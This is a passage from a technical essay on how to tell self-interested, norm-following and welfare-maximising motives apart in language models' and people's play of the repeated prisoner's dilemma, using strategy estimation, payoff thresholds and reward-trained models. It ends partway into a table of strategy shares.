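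Cooperation between the copies fell from 86–93% in the first round to 72–80% in the tenth. This looks like retaliation gradually spreading after early defections. It was not deliberate defection at the end, because the models did not know that the tenth round would be the last.

The researchers fixed the length because long conversations would have exceeded what the model could handle. The fixed length also gave them ten rounds of play even at δ = 0.5, where a supergame with a real random ending lasts two rounds on average. The estimates therefore include reactions that would rarely occur in the game as described to the model. These reactions help identify the model's strategy, as long as it still played round 9 as if the game could continue.

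### Three models against random opponents

Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play against programs that cooperated with a fixed probability in each round, whatever the model did. They varied this probability from 0 to 1 and ran 100 games for each value. When the opponent cooperated in less than about 60% of rounds, GRIM best described all three models. With more cooperative opponents, ALLC best described Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while GRIM still best described Llama 3. No other strategy on the list fitted well.

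The scores behind these results are probably not strategy shares, although the paper calls the method strategy frequency estimation. According to the 2024 version, each game gets a score between 0 and 1 for every strategy, and the final scores are averages over games. The paper says the scores need not add up to one because the method is a "mixture approach", but the shares in a mixture model always add up to one.

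Estimating each game separately would not change this. With only one player, the likelihood is a weighted average of the likelihoods under each strategy, so it is highest when all the weight is on the strategy that fits best. That strategy would score 1 and the others 0. Averaging over 100 games would then give the proportion of games in which each strategy fits best, and these proportions would also add up to 1.

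The scores most likely measure how closely the model's actions resemble each strategy's. They cannot be strategy shares, because they do not add up to one, and the graph's caption in the paper describes them as a measure of similarity. A score of 0.9 for GRIM would then mean that GRIM is a close match, and another strategy could also score 0.9. The scores can still show which strategy fits best, but they are not comparable with the percentages for GPT-5.2 or with human strategy shares.

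The paper's claim that the models were more cooperative than people in hostile conditions depends on the difference between GRIM, which the models played, and ALLD, which people tend to play there. Against an opponent who cooperates half of the time, the first defection comes in round 2 on average. GRIM defects in every round after that, so it differs from ALLD in only about two rounds out of 100. The results do show that the models usually started by cooperating, but their play in the other 98 rounds would fit ALLD just as well.

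The random opponents kept returning to cooperation, which gave the models many chances to forgive that the experiment with GPT-5.2 largely lacked. Neither Llama 2 nor Llama 3 was playing tit-for-tat (TFT), since a TFT player would have cooperated about as often as its opponent did. Llama 2 cooperated in almost no rounds when its opponent cooperated 40% of the time, and Llama 3 cooperated in less than 30% of rounds against every opponent that ever defected.

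Forgiveness had no practical value in these games. If the opponent cooperates with probability α, cooperating earns an average of 3α points a round and defecting earns 4α + 1, which is always more. A model that worked this out would have stopped cooperating, even if it forgives partners who respond to its moves. Because the games had a stated length of 100 rounds, a selfish player also had a reason to defect from the start, even if it thought its opponent might respond.

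The models also could not have followed GRIM literally, because the prompt showed only the last ten rounds. In the sample prompt, even the totals of past actions cover only those rounds. If an opponent cooperates 90% of the time, there is a 35% chance that it has not defected in the last ten rounds, in which case the prompt shows no defection to punish. Llama 3 rarely cooperated with such opponents. It may have been responding to its own earlier defections, which the prompt still showed, or it may have been willing to exploit a cooperative partner.

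Fontana and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in June 2025, when the three models it covers were already old. In the abstract, they again describe Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 as more cooperative than people, and Llama 3 as uncooperative unless its opponent always cooperates.

### Classifiers as an alternative

An analyst can train a supervised classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, instead of fitting a mixture model. The analyst simulates many games by players with known strategies, adds some trembles, and trains the program to identify the strategy from the record of play. The program can then label each of a language model's games with a strategy.

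A classifier can learn from any feature of the record, including how mistakes are spread over a game, and the analyst does not have to write down a likelihood. But the simulated opponents in the training games need to resemble the real ones. A classifier trained on games against random opponents will have seen many returns to cooperation after a defection, and may do badly on games against people who never cooperate again after one.

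Counting the labels also gives biased shares if the program mislabels some players. Suppose that 80% of players follow TFT and 20% follow GRIM, and that the program labels 90% of each group correctly. It will label 74% of players as TFT, including 72% who follow TFT and 2% who follow GRIM. The analyst can correct for this by measuring the error rates on simulated games and solving for the true share, (0.74 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.80. A mixture model makes this kind of correction automatically if its candidate list and tremble rate are right.

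Neither method can make up for a lack of defections. In the GPT-5.2 treatment with chat before play, cooperation never broke down in about 370 of 504 supergames. A classifier that sees only the actions must give the same answer for any two of these supergames of equal length. If it has to name one strategy, it might label them all TFT or all ALLC, depending on its training examples. Either result would look more certain than a mixture estimate with a large standard error but contain no more information.

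### Where the studies agree

All three studies found that language models usually start by cooperating. GPT-5.2 did so in 89–100% of supergames, depending on the treatment and the supergame, and GPT-3.5 did so in 86–93% of its games against itself. The estimated share of ALLD (always defect) was zero for GPT-5.2 and 4–8% for GPT-3.5. When cooperation between GPT-5.2 and a person broke down, the person had almost always defected first. Initial cooperation is the best supported of the shared findings because it depends on opening moves and first defections, which can be counted without a list of candidate strategies.

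The studies also find that the models often retaliate, but they differ on how. The disagreement is clearest for GPT-3.5 because two of the studies tested it. Against copies of itself, it seemed to use a wide range of strategies, with TFT, GRIM and the WSLS family each at 20–26% on average. Against random opponents, its play looked like GRIM or ALLC, depending on how often the opponent cooperated. The two experiments used different opponents, payoffs, temperatures, action names and endings, so there is no way to tell which of these caused the results to differ.

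The prompt may matter as much as any of them. Each study estimated strategies from essentially one wording of its instructions, and changed only the payoffs, the continuation probability or the rules for chatting. Ye and colleagues showed that just reformatting a prompt can change how often GPT-5.2 cooperates. The standard error of 6 percentage points on GPT-5.2's TFT share of 90% reflects only how much the estimate would vary if the experimenters repeated the study with the same prompt.

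## Which strategies fit self-interest, a norm or concern for total welfare

GPT-5.2's estimated 90% share of TFT is compatible with all three motives for cooperation. An analyst can narrow them down by working out how a player with each motive would act, then looking for positions where their actions would differ. Except where noted, the examples below use the 2011 payoffs with R = 40, T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, and δ = 3/4.

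### Self-interest depends on beliefs

A self-interested player chooses whatever strategy earns it the most, given what it believes about its partner. The table gives a player's expected points over a supergame.

| Player's strategy | Partner plays ALLD | Partner plays TFT or GRIM | Partner plays ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 48 | 160 | 160 |
| TFT or GRIM | 87 | 160 | 160 |
| ALLD | 100 | 125 | 200 |

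No strategy is best against every partner. If all partners play ALLD, TFT or GRIM, a player who expects at least 27% of them to play TFT or GRIM can expect to earn more from TFT than from ALLD. A selfish player who expects 20% would therefore play ALLD, while an equally selfish player who expects 40% would play TFT. The difference in their estimated strategies would reflect their different beliefs about partners, since their motives are the same.

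Selfish players have another option if some partners may be unconditional cooperators. A "prober" defects in round 1 and cooperates in round 2. If the partner doesn't retaliate in round 2, the prober defects from then on. If the partner does, the prober cooperates in round 3 and plays TFT afterwards. Probing earns 192.5 points against ALLC. Against TFT it earns 149, which is 11 fewer than steady cooperation, and against GRIM the loss is much larger, about 52 points. When all partners play either ALLC or TFT, probing beats both TFT and ALLD if the player expects between 25% and 76% of them to play ALLC.

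### Total payoff

Cooperating raises the two players' total by 18 points when the partner cooperates (from 62 to 80) and by 12 when the partner defects (from 50 to 62). A player who wants the highest total, and whose actions don't influence the partner, should always cooperate (ALLC).

This argument holds only if 2R > T + S and T + S > 2P. The second condition is not part of the definition of a prisoner's dilemma, and when it fails, a player who maximises the total should defect against a defector. The payoffs that Anwar and Georgalos used with GPT-5.2 satisfy the second condition only narrowly, since T + S is 37 and 2P is 34.

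A player who cares only about the total may still retaliate if punishment can change the partner's behaviour. One round of punishment lowers the total by 12 points. If it leads a persistent defector to cooperate for good, it raises the total by 18 points in every later round, which adds up to 54 points on average. Punishing once is then worthwhile if the chance of success is at least 22%, or at least 67% with δ = 1/2.

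Concern for total welfare is much harder to reconcile with GRIM. Once a partner has gone back to cooperating, a GRIM player who keeps defecting lowers the total by 18 points a round, and further punishment can achieve nothing more in that supergame.

### What different norms permit

An analyst can identify which strategies fit a norm only after specifying what the norm requires. The table compares four possible norms. D-TFT defects in round 1 and then plays tit-for-tat, and TF2T defects only after two defections in a row by the other player.

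| Strategy | Always cooperate | Never be the first to defect | Never defect on a partner who cooperated last round | Return like for like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Violates |
| TFT | Violates | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| TF2T | Violates | Permitted | Permitted | Violates |
| GRIM, T2, WSLS | Violates | Permitted | Violates | Violates |
| D-TFT | Violates | Violates | Permitted | Permitted, if the norm doesn't cover round 1 |
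| ALLD | Violates | Violates | Violates | Violates |

The norm against defecting on a cooperator permits four strategies in the table, which range from complete tolerance to immediate retaliation. It doesn't restrict how to treat a defector, so a player who cares only about this norm could respond to a defection in any way. GRIM violates the norm only if the partner goes back to cooperating. If the partner never does, a GRIM player breaks no rule in the table except the one that requires cooperation every time.

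Even ALLD can be hard to interpret. When both players defect in every round, neither defects on someone who cooperated in the previous round. A player who believes in returning like for like, but expects everyone to defect, might start by defecting and never meet a partner who proves that expectation wrong. Unless a partner cooperates, an observer can't distinguish this player from one who would exploit a cooperator.

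### Caring partly about the other player

A player may also care about its partner's payoff, but less than about its own. Suppose it maximises its own points plus w times its partner's points. If w is 0, the player is purely self-interested, and if w is 1, it maximises the two players' total points.

Consider a single round, leaving aside any effect on the future. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives R + wR and defecting gives T + wS, so the player cooperates if

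w > (T − R) / (R − S)

Against a defector, cooperating gives S + wT and defecting gives P + wP, so the player cooperates if

w > (P − S) / (T − P)

With R = 40, these thresholds are 10/28, or 0.36, and 13/25, or 0.52. A player with a weight of 0.45 chooses whichever action it expects its partner to choose. If it expects the partner to repeat the partner's previous action, it plays exactly like TFT after round 1, although it cares about neither reciprocity nor the future.

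The payoffs determine whether this imitation is possible:

| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Cooperates with a cooperator if w exceeds | Cooperates with a defector if w exceeds | Behaviour at weights in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 experiment: 50, 32, 25, 12 | 0.90 | 0.52 | Cooperates only with defectors |
| 2011 experiment: 50, 40, 25, 12 | 0.36 | 0.52 | Looks like reciprocity |
| 2011 experiment: 50, 48, 25, 12 | 0.06 | 0.52 | Looks like reciprocity |
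| GPT-5.2 against people: 37, 30, 17, 0 | 0.23 | 0.85 | Looks like reciprocity |
| Textbook values: 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.25 | Cooperates only with defectors |
| 2012 noisy game: cost 2, benefit 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | No such weights |

The behaviour in the first row is odd but follows from the payoffs. With R = 32, cooperating with a cooperator raises the total by only 2 points, from 62 to 64, while cooperating with a defector raises it by 12. In the experiment with GPT-5.2, any weight between 0.23 and 0.85 would produce behaviour that resembles reciprocity, so a high share of TFT in that game is weak evidence against concern for the partner.

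An opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting can help to separate the two. A TFT player copies the opponent's last action, so it cooperates when the opponent defects and defects when the opponent cooperates. A player with a weight of 0.45 who has noticed the pattern cooperates when it expects the opponent to cooperate and defects when it expects the opponent to defect.

The future matters to such a player too. With R = 32 and δ = 1/2, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation if both players put a weight of at least 0.41 on the other's payoff. The threat isn't enough if both players are selfish, and cooperation in a single round would require a weight of at least 0.90. If both weights are also below 0.52, the players would be willing to carry out the punishment. Someone who plays GRIM in this treatment may therefore be combining moderate concern for the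 partner with an interest in the future, so no single label fits that player well.

Dislike of unequal payoffs produces a similar pattern. Suppose a player subtracts b points from its own payoff for each point it is ahead. It then cooperates with a cooperator if b exceeds (T − R)/(T − S), or 0.26 at R = 40. It never cooperates with a defector in a single round, because it would earn fewer points and fall further behind.

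Researchers can also quantify how strongly a player follows a norm. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2025) uses *homo moralis*, a type of player from economic theory who balances their own payoff against the Kantian question of what would happen if everyone acted the same way. In the usual formula, the player gives weight k to the payoff they would receive if their partner copied their action, and 1 − k to their actual payoff. At R = 40, the player cooperates with an expected cooperator if k is above 0.40 and with an expected defector if k is above 0.46. A player with k above 0.46 therefore plays ALLC, as does one who maximises the total payoff, while a player with k between 0.40 and 0.46 looks like a reciprocator.

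### Strategies that reveal more about motives

The usual candidate lists contain strategies that are common or theoretically important, and most of these fit several motives. An analyst who wants to learn about motives can add strategies that fit some motives but not others.

Anwar and Georgalos did something similar in their 2024 experiment on a shared project. Their list contained free-riders, who never contribute; "altruists", who always do; and conditional cooperators, who contribute if they are first in line or can see that someone before them has contributed. The fourth type was a self-interested player who contributes to encourage those who come later, which can make sense for people who don't know their own place in line. About 25% of subjects matched this type, and the share of free-riders was not statistically significant. So some contributions were at least compatible with selfish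 calculation. But the label "altruist" covers anyone who always contributes, including a person who does so because a rule demands it.

Five kinds of behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma are especially useful for distinguishing between self-interest, adherence to a norm and concern for total welfare. In the table, "the norm" means the rule against defecting on a partner who cooperated last round.

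| Behaviour | Self-interest | The norm | Total payoff, or a norm of always cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a partner who never retaliates | Supports | Counts against | Counts against |
| Probing with one defection | Supports | Counts against, after round 1 | Counts against |
| Defecting shortly before a known end | Supports | Counts against, if the partner has been cooperating | Counts against |
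| Accepting punishment after one's own defection | Fits, if the future is long enough | Fits, but the norm doesn't require it | Supports |
| Cooperating with a persistent defector | Counts against | Fits, but the norm doesn't require it | Supports |

Exploiting an unconditional cooperator is the clearest sign of self-interest, because the partner loses 28 points a round and the player gains only 10. The experimenter has to make clear to the player that the partner won't retaliate. For a language model, the experimenter can supply a written history in which the model has defected several times and the partner has cooperated throughout. A model that still cooperates after this is giving up 10 points a round, provided it has interpreted the history correctly.

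**Probing** is easy to confuse with a tremble. The prober described earlier probes at the start, but other players may wait for a run of mutual cooperation, as some of Romero and Rosokha's subjects seem to have done. The moves after the defection are more informative than the defection itself, because a prober keeps defecting if the partner doesn't retaliate, while a player who defected by mistake goes back to cooperating.

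**Defecting near a known end** can be written as a threshold strategy, which follows GRIM until a fixed round and then always defects. A player who switches in round 7 of 8, after steady mutual cooperation, breaks the norm when the partner has only one round left to respond. But the player may switch only because it expects the partner to defect and wants to avoid being exploited.

**Accepting punishment** is often in a player's own interest, even though it looks like remorse. Suppose a player has defected by mistake and its TFT partner is about to retaliate. If the player cooperates through the punishment, it expects 132 points from then on. If it follows TFT itself, the two take turns retaliating and it expects 113. If it defects for good, it expects 100. A selfish player should therefore accept the punishment. Defecting for good becomes better only if δ is below 0.46. To include this behaviour,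 the analyst can add a version of TFT that doesn't retaliate when the partner is punishing the player's own unprovoked defection. After a history of DC, CD (with the model's action first in each pair), this strategy cooperates and TFT defects.

A player who cooperates with a persistent defector earns 13 points a round less than by defecting. A selfish player might do this for a short time to win the partner over. If success would bring permanent cooperation, another round of trying is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 29%. After ten defections in a row, a chance that high is hard to believe, so continued cooperation is strong evidence against self-interest. It doesn't show whether the player cares about the total or follows a rule of always cooperating. Telling these apart requires different payoffs, because both lead to ALLC in the standard game.

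Most of these behaviours can appear only if the experiment includes partners that prompt them, such as one that never retaliates and one that always defects.

### Giving money and cooperating

Another way to study motives is to measure them in a separate task. In a dictator game, one person divides a sum of money with another who has no say, so a selfish player keeps everything. In *Who cooperates in repeated games*, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) compared people's giving in a dictator game with their play in a noisy repeated prisoner's dilemma. People who gave more also cooperated more, but only when the payoffs ruled out a cooperative equilibrium.

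This pattern makes sense if both selfish and generous people cooperate when it pays, so that generosity visibly affects behaviour only when cooperation doesn't pay. The researchers also found that neither inequity aversion nor concern for efficiency (the total payoff) explained any common strategy better than maximising money did. Dreber and colleagues conclude that people cooperate in repeated games mainly for their own long-term payoff, and that altruism is not a major source of differences in how they play.

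A missing correlation means only that generosity, as measured by giving, didn't predict who cooperated. Some cooperators may still have been generous. Giving is also an imperfect measure of generosity, since some people may share money because they think a rule requires it.

The same test is harder to run on a language model, because separate runs with the same prompt lack the lasting differences in generosity found between people. An experimenter could compare several models or prompts instead, but prompting a model to be generous may change both kinds of behaviour directly. The correlation would then be weak evidence about the motive behind the model's ordinary play.

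### What players expect of each other

Whether a strategy serves a player's self-interest depends on what the player believes their partner will do, so measuring beliefs gives a more direct test of self-interest. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021) asked about 300 people for the probability that their partner would cooperate. From the fifth supergame on, subjects answered in every round, after choosing their own action but before seeing their partner's. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning a prize. The questions had no detectable effect on cooperation. The payoffs were T = 63, R = 51, P = 39 and S = 22, and supergames either had δ = 7/8 or always lasted eight rounds.

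A series of such answers can reveal which strategies a player expects. Suppose a player believes that its partner follows ALLD, ALLC or GRIM. If the player gives a 60% chance that the partner will cooperate in round 1, it must assign a 40% chance to ALLD. The player then defects in round 1 while the partner cooperates. The partner's cooperation rules out ALLD, and because the player defected, only ALLC would cooperate in round 2. If the player now gives a 10% chance of cooperation in round 2, its original belief was 6% ALLC and 54% GRIM.

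The researchers estimated each subject's strategy from their actions and each group's beliefs from the stated probabilities, without requiring the two to be consistent. These are the results for the six most common strategies in games with a random ending. GRIM2 defects in every later round after two consecutive rounds in which someone defected.

| Strategy | Estimated share | What its followers mostly expected | Was it the best choice, given those beliefs? |
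|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 36% | 28% GRIM, 25% TFT, 19% TF2T, 14% GRIM2 | Almost exactly |
| GRIM | 18% | 80% GRIM, 13% TFT | Almost exactly |
| GRIM2 | 11% | 31% GRIM2, 23% ALLC, 23% TF2T, 22% GRIM | Almost exactly |
| ALLC | 11% | 80% ALLC, 20% TFT | No, it was the worst |
| TF2T | 10% | 40% TF2T, 33% GRIM, 27% ALLC | Almost exactly |
| ALLD | 9% | 100% ALLD | Almost exactly |

Five strategies, with a combined share of 84%, were close to the most profitable choice for people with those beliefs. Self-interest predicts this result, but the result does not prove self-interest, because someone who plays TFT on principle also does well when most partners cooperate conditionally. The comparison also covers only ten strategies, none of which tests whether a partner would tolerate an occasional defection.

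ALLC reveals more about motives because it goes against the player's self-interest. ALLC players who expected 80% of partners to play ALLC and 20% to play TFT could expect 51 points a round from ALLC and 58.8 from ALLD. By choosing ALLC, they gave up 7.8 points a round, and their partners got about 26 more. Valuing a partner's point at 0.30 of their own would be enough to make ALLC the better choice for them. If they had known that their partner played ALLC, that value would have had to be 0.41. Aoyagi and colleagues suggest that concern for others could explain the choice, but a norm of always cooperating would explain it equally well.

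The evidence about these players is limited. The researchers assigned each subject to one strategy, and assigned only roughly seven of about 140 people (5%) to ALLC. The standard error of these players' 80% expectation is 33 percentage points. People also tended to overestimate how many others played as they did, so the ALLC players' trust may partly reflect their own behaviour.

In the eight-round games, the most common strategies were those that defect near the end. An estimated 30% of subjects played strategies that switch to defection in round 7, 22% in round 8 and 8% in round 6. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, subjects put the chance that their partner would cooperate in round 8 at less than 60%, compared with more than 95% in games with a random ending. Some may therefore have defected because they expected to be exploited. But subjects with the same stated beliefs were also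 more likely to defect in later rounds. The shrinking value of future cooperation can explain that difference, but fear of the partner's defection can't.

Playing ALLD was poor evidence of self-interest in these games. The 12% of subjects who followed it mostly expected partners to cooperate until round 7. Given those beliefs, ALLD was close to the worst choice they could make, and they could have earned much more by cooperating for most of the supergame. Spite, caution or a failure to plan ahead would each fit their choice better than careful selfishness.

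An experimenter can ask a language model the same question after each action, preferably using a separate copy so that the answer doesn't become part of the history. But the answer may differ from the belief that guided the action. Chaipat and colleagues found that a model's view of its opponent can change during its reasoning, so its reported belief could depend on when it is asked. Telling the model which program it faces partly avoids this problem, but the model may still respond suboptimally. Aoyagi and colleagues cite an experiment by Duffy and others in which people failed to choose the best response to robots they knew were playing GRIM.

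### Models trained on known rewards

Researchers can choose the objective themselves by training a model to earn a particular reward. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, did this with Gemma2-2b-it, a small open-weight model that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They used a selfish reward, a reward based on a norm, a reward equal to the total payoff, and a mixture. The norm was the one against defecting on a partner who had just cooperated. If a player fully learned each reward, it would act as follows:

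| Reward | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Depends on how the partner will respond | Depends on how the partner will respond |
| Penalty for breaking the norm | Cooperate | Either action |
| Total payoff | Cooperate | Cooperate, unless punishment would help |
| Own payoff plus the penalty | Cooperate, if the penalty is large enough | Depends on how the partner will respond |

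The model trained on the total payoff cooperated nearly all the time, so it also followed the norm, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. Counting violations of the norm therefore could not distinguish it from a model trained to follow the norm. Only their play after a defection could, and there the norm-based reward favors neither move. The norm-trained model's choice in that position must come from its earlier training or from chance.

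*MoralReason* (2025) argues that the games Tennant and colleagues used to test their trained models were too similar to the training game to show that the models had learned a general morality. The study trained models on written moral dilemmas and tested them on unfamiliar ones. Training in duty-based ethics raised a model's score for agreement with that view from about 0.21 to 0.66. But answering dilemmas differs from playing against a partner who can retaliate, so this result doesn't settle how such a model would treat a defector.

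Models trained for self-interest learn different strategies depending on their partner, as the theory predicts. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open-weight models to maximise their own rewards while playing copies of themselves. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all of them drifted towards defection, even though the actions were called A and B and the prompt didn't name the game. When the researchers trained a new model, again only on its own reward, against a fixed agent with a tit-for-tat-like strategy, the model learned to cooperate.

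They had produced that fixed agent with a method called Advantage Alignment, which takes into account that a player's actions affect what its partner will do later. Ordinary training reinforces an action according to the agent's own advantage, meaning how much better the action turned out for the agent than its average. Advantage Alignment adds the partner's advantage, multiplied by a weight:

weight at time t = βγ × Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) × A_k

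Here A_k is the agent's own advantage in earlier round k, γ discounts distant rounds, and β sets the strength of the term. If the agent has recently done well, the weight is positive and training favours actions that help the partner. If it has done badly, the weight is negative and training favours actions that hurt the partner.

The formula resembles the weight w on a partner's payoff, except that its size and sign depend on what has happened. One could call the result reciprocity, because the agent learns to help partners who have been good to it, or self-interest, because the method is meant to make cooperation the partner's best response and so raise the agent's own reward. Even knowing the training rule completely doesn't settle which description is right. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, so the method does not reliably produce reciprocity.

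The trained agents behaved inconsistently in the exploitation test. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with an agent that always cooperated, although defecting would have earned them more. In two games about dividing items, they partly exploited cooperative partners. In one of these, the agent averaged 134 points a round, and its partner, which always cooperated, averaged 103. Tests of the prisoner's dilemma alone would have suggested that the agents followed a norm. More likely, they cooperated there because they had trained against current and earlier versions of themselves and so had little practice with partners who never retaliate. Failing to exploit a cooperator is therefore weaker evidence about motives than exploiting one.

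Piche and colleagues also trained agents on the sum of both players' rewards. They tested these agents in a game where two players exchange messages and then divide coins worth ten times as much to one player as to the other. The table gives the average reward per round.

| Pair of agents | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trained on the sum | 49.9 | 49.9 | 99.8 |
| Trained on the sum, against trained on own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 | 68.1 |
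| Advantage Alignment, against trained on own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 | 56.2 |
| Both trained on own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55.0 |

The agent trained on the sum earns little against a selfish partner, and the researchers describe it as easily exploited. By its own objective, however, it does better than the tit-for-tat-style agent, with a total of 68.1 rather than 56.2. Low earnings against a defector therefore do not show that such an agent has made a mistake, since they may result from the objective it was given.

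A model trained on an objective in one game may not behave in another as the objective's formula implies. Lu and colleagues trained one version of GPT-4o on self-interested choices and another on the Kantian choices of *homo moralis*, then had them set prices in a market with two sellers. If both sellers charge more, both earn more, up to the price that a monopolist would charge. A Kantian seller, who asks what would happen if both sellers did the same, should therefore charge more than a selfish one, at least if the question covers only the two sellers. The Kantian version instead charged less, whether the prompt hinted at collusion or stressed competition. It may have learned to consider customers as well, or learned a general idea of fair dealing instead of the formula. It would look less cooperative than the selfish version in a two-player estimation that counts high prices as cooperation.

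## Changing the game to separate selfish from norm-driven cooperation

A player's motive is easier to infer from how its strategy changes between games than from its strategy in one game. A selfish player has less reason to cooperate if the supergame is likely to end soon, while a player following a rule such as "always cooperate" will cooperate however long the supergame lasts. An experimenter can estimate strategy shares in several games that differ in one respect, then compare any changes in the shares with those expected under each motive.

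Cooperation rates are less useful for this comparison. Suppose half of the players follow TFT in two games, and the other half follow ALLD in the first game and ALLC in the second. The TFT players will cooperate more in the second game because they meet more cooperators, although their rule and their 50% share of the players stay the same.

### When cooperation pays a selfish player

Suppose a selfish player knows that its partner follows GRIM. If it always cooperates, it earns R in every round, for an expected total of R/(1 − δ). If it always defects, it earns T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

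δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the 2011 payoffs, this threshold is 0.72 for R = 32, 0.40 for R = 40 and 0.08 for R = 48. Below it, selfish players cannot sustain steady mutual cooperation, because even permanent retaliation is too weak a threat.

The formula does not include S, since a player who is sure that its partner will start by cooperating does not expect to be exploited. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, criticise this omission, which leaves the threshold the same however much a lone cooperator stands to lose.

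To include this risk, suppose the player thinks that its partner follows GRIM with probability p and ALLD otherwise. If the partner follows GRIM, the player gains (R − δP)/(1 − δ) − T by playing GRIM instead of ALLD. If the partner follows ALLD, the player loses P − S in the first round, and after that both defect anyway. When δ is above the first threshold, GRIM is the better choice if p is greater than

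p* = (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − δP)/(1 − δ) − T]

With R = 40 and δ = 3/4, the possible gain is 35 points and the possible loss is 13, so p* is 13/48, or about 0.27. Economists call the range of beliefs from zero to p* the basin of attraction of ALLD, so p* is the size of the basin. A large basin means a selfish player needs high confidence in its partner before it will cooperate.

Cooperation is "risk dominant" if GRIM is the better choice for a player who thinks the other player is equally likely to play GRIM or ALLD. Setting p* to 1/2 and solving for δ gives δ* = (T − R + P − S) / (T − S), the same threshold as in Breitmoser's condition for a semi-grim equilibrium, given earlier.

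| | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest δ at which cooperation can be an equilibrium | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Lowest δ at which cooperation is risk dominant | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Basin of ALLD at δ = 1/2 | All beliefs | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Basin of ALLD at δ = 3/4 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

These figures predict the direction in which selfish players' shares will move, but not how far. When R is 40 and δ rises from 1/2 to 3/4, only selfish players who put the chance of a GRIM partner between 27% and 72% should switch from ALLD to a cooperative strategy. If no player's belief is in that range, the shares should stay the same.

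### What each objective predicts

The next table applies to the 2011 payoffs with R = 40, unless a row changes them.

| Change to the game | Self-interest | Highest total payoff | Norm of always cooperating | Norm of returning like for like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise δ | Less ALLD, more conditional cooperation | Still cooperates, but punishment is more often worthwhile | No change | No change in the rule |
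| Raise R | Less ALLD, more conditional cooperation | Still cooperates, but punishment is more often worthwhile | No change | No change in the rule |
| Announce the last round | Defects in it, and perhaps earlier | Cooperates in it, even with a defector | Cooperates in it | Copies the partner's last action |
| Play a single round | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Depends on what it expects, since there is no earlier action to return |
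| Multiply all payoffs by ten | No change | No change | No change | No change |

Announcing the last round separates two kinds of TFT player. A player that retaliates only to bring its partner back to cooperation has no reason to retaliate in that round, while a player that follows a norm of returning like for like still retaliates.

Multiplying the payoffs by ten serves as a control, because it should not affect a player with any of these objectives. All three formulas above are ratios of payoff differences, so the factor of ten cancels out, and the ranking of totals stays the same. If the strategy shares change anyway, the player is responding to something else, such as how the numbers look. The size of that change is a baseline for judging the effects of other changes to the game. For example, if multiplying the payoffs moves the ALLD share by 15 points, a 15-point shift after a change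 in δ is weak evidence of self-interest.

However, a player may follow a norm only while doing so means giving up few points. Someone who will give up at most 15 points a round to avoid defecting on a cooperator will cooperate when defecting would gain 10 points, but defect when it would gain 100. With human subjects, larger payoffs also mean more real money, which could change how carefully they think or how much risk they accept. So the analyst needs to explain any response to the placebo before interpreting the other changes.

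### Separating concern for the total from an unconditional norm

None of the changes in the table cleanly separates a player who wants the highest total from one who believes in always cooperating. In the 2011 game, cooperating with a defector raises the total from 50 to 62, so both types of player cooperate.

Lowering S from 12 to −10 makes their choices differ. T + S is now 40, while 2P is 50. If the partner is certain to defect, a player who wants the highest combined payoff should therefore defect too, while one who always cooperates on principle should still cooperate. Mutual cooperation still gives the highest combined payoff, at 80.

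This test works only if the player is certain that its partner will defect. Suppose the player thinks that one more round of cooperation might persuade its partner to cooperate for good. Cooperating lowers the player's total by 10 points now, but success raises it by 30 points a round for an expected three more rounds at δ = 3/4. A player who wants the highest total should therefore cooperate if the chance of success is above 11%. The experimenter can remove this selfish reason to cooperate by telling the player that the partner is a program that always defects, or by using a single round in which the partner has already defected.

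Lowering S also affects selfish players in ordinary supergames. It leaves the equilibrium threshold at 0.40 but raises the basin of ALLD at δ = 3/4 from 0.27 to 0.50. A selfish player who expects 40% of partners to play GRIM would then switch from GRIM to ALLD. An experimenter who looked only at overall cooperation could mistake this switch for concern about the total. Raising δ to 7/8 brings the basin back to 0.27 but lengthens the average supergame from four rounds to eight.

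A player who cooperates with a defector loses 13 points when S is 12 and 35 points when S is −10. Someone who follows the norm only up to a loss of 20 points would therefore switch to defection when S is −10, just like the player who wants the highest combined total. A third game with T = 72 and S = −10 can separate them, because the loss is still 35 points but cooperation again raises the combined total, by 12 points.

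| Partner certain to defect | T = 50, S = 12 | T = 50, S = −10 | T = 72, S = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the player of cooperating | 13 | 35 | 35 |
| Effect of cooperating on the total | +12 | −10 | +12 |
| Self-interest | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Highest total payoff | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| Norm of always cooperating | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| The same norm, up to a cost of 20 points | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

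A player who gives its partner's payoff 60% as much weight as its own would make the same three choices as the player in the last row. The test can therefore identify a player who weighs both payoffs equally, but it can't distinguish partial concern for the partner from a norm that the player follows only up to a certain loss of payoff.

### Strategy shares in six games

The 2011 experiment varied both δ and R, so it shows how people's strategies respond to changes in them. The following table gives the shares, in per cent, that Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated from the play of experienced subjects, with treatments ordered from the largest basin of ALLD to the smallest.

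| Treatment | Basin of ALLD | ALLD | ALLC | TFT | GRIM | T2 | WSLS |
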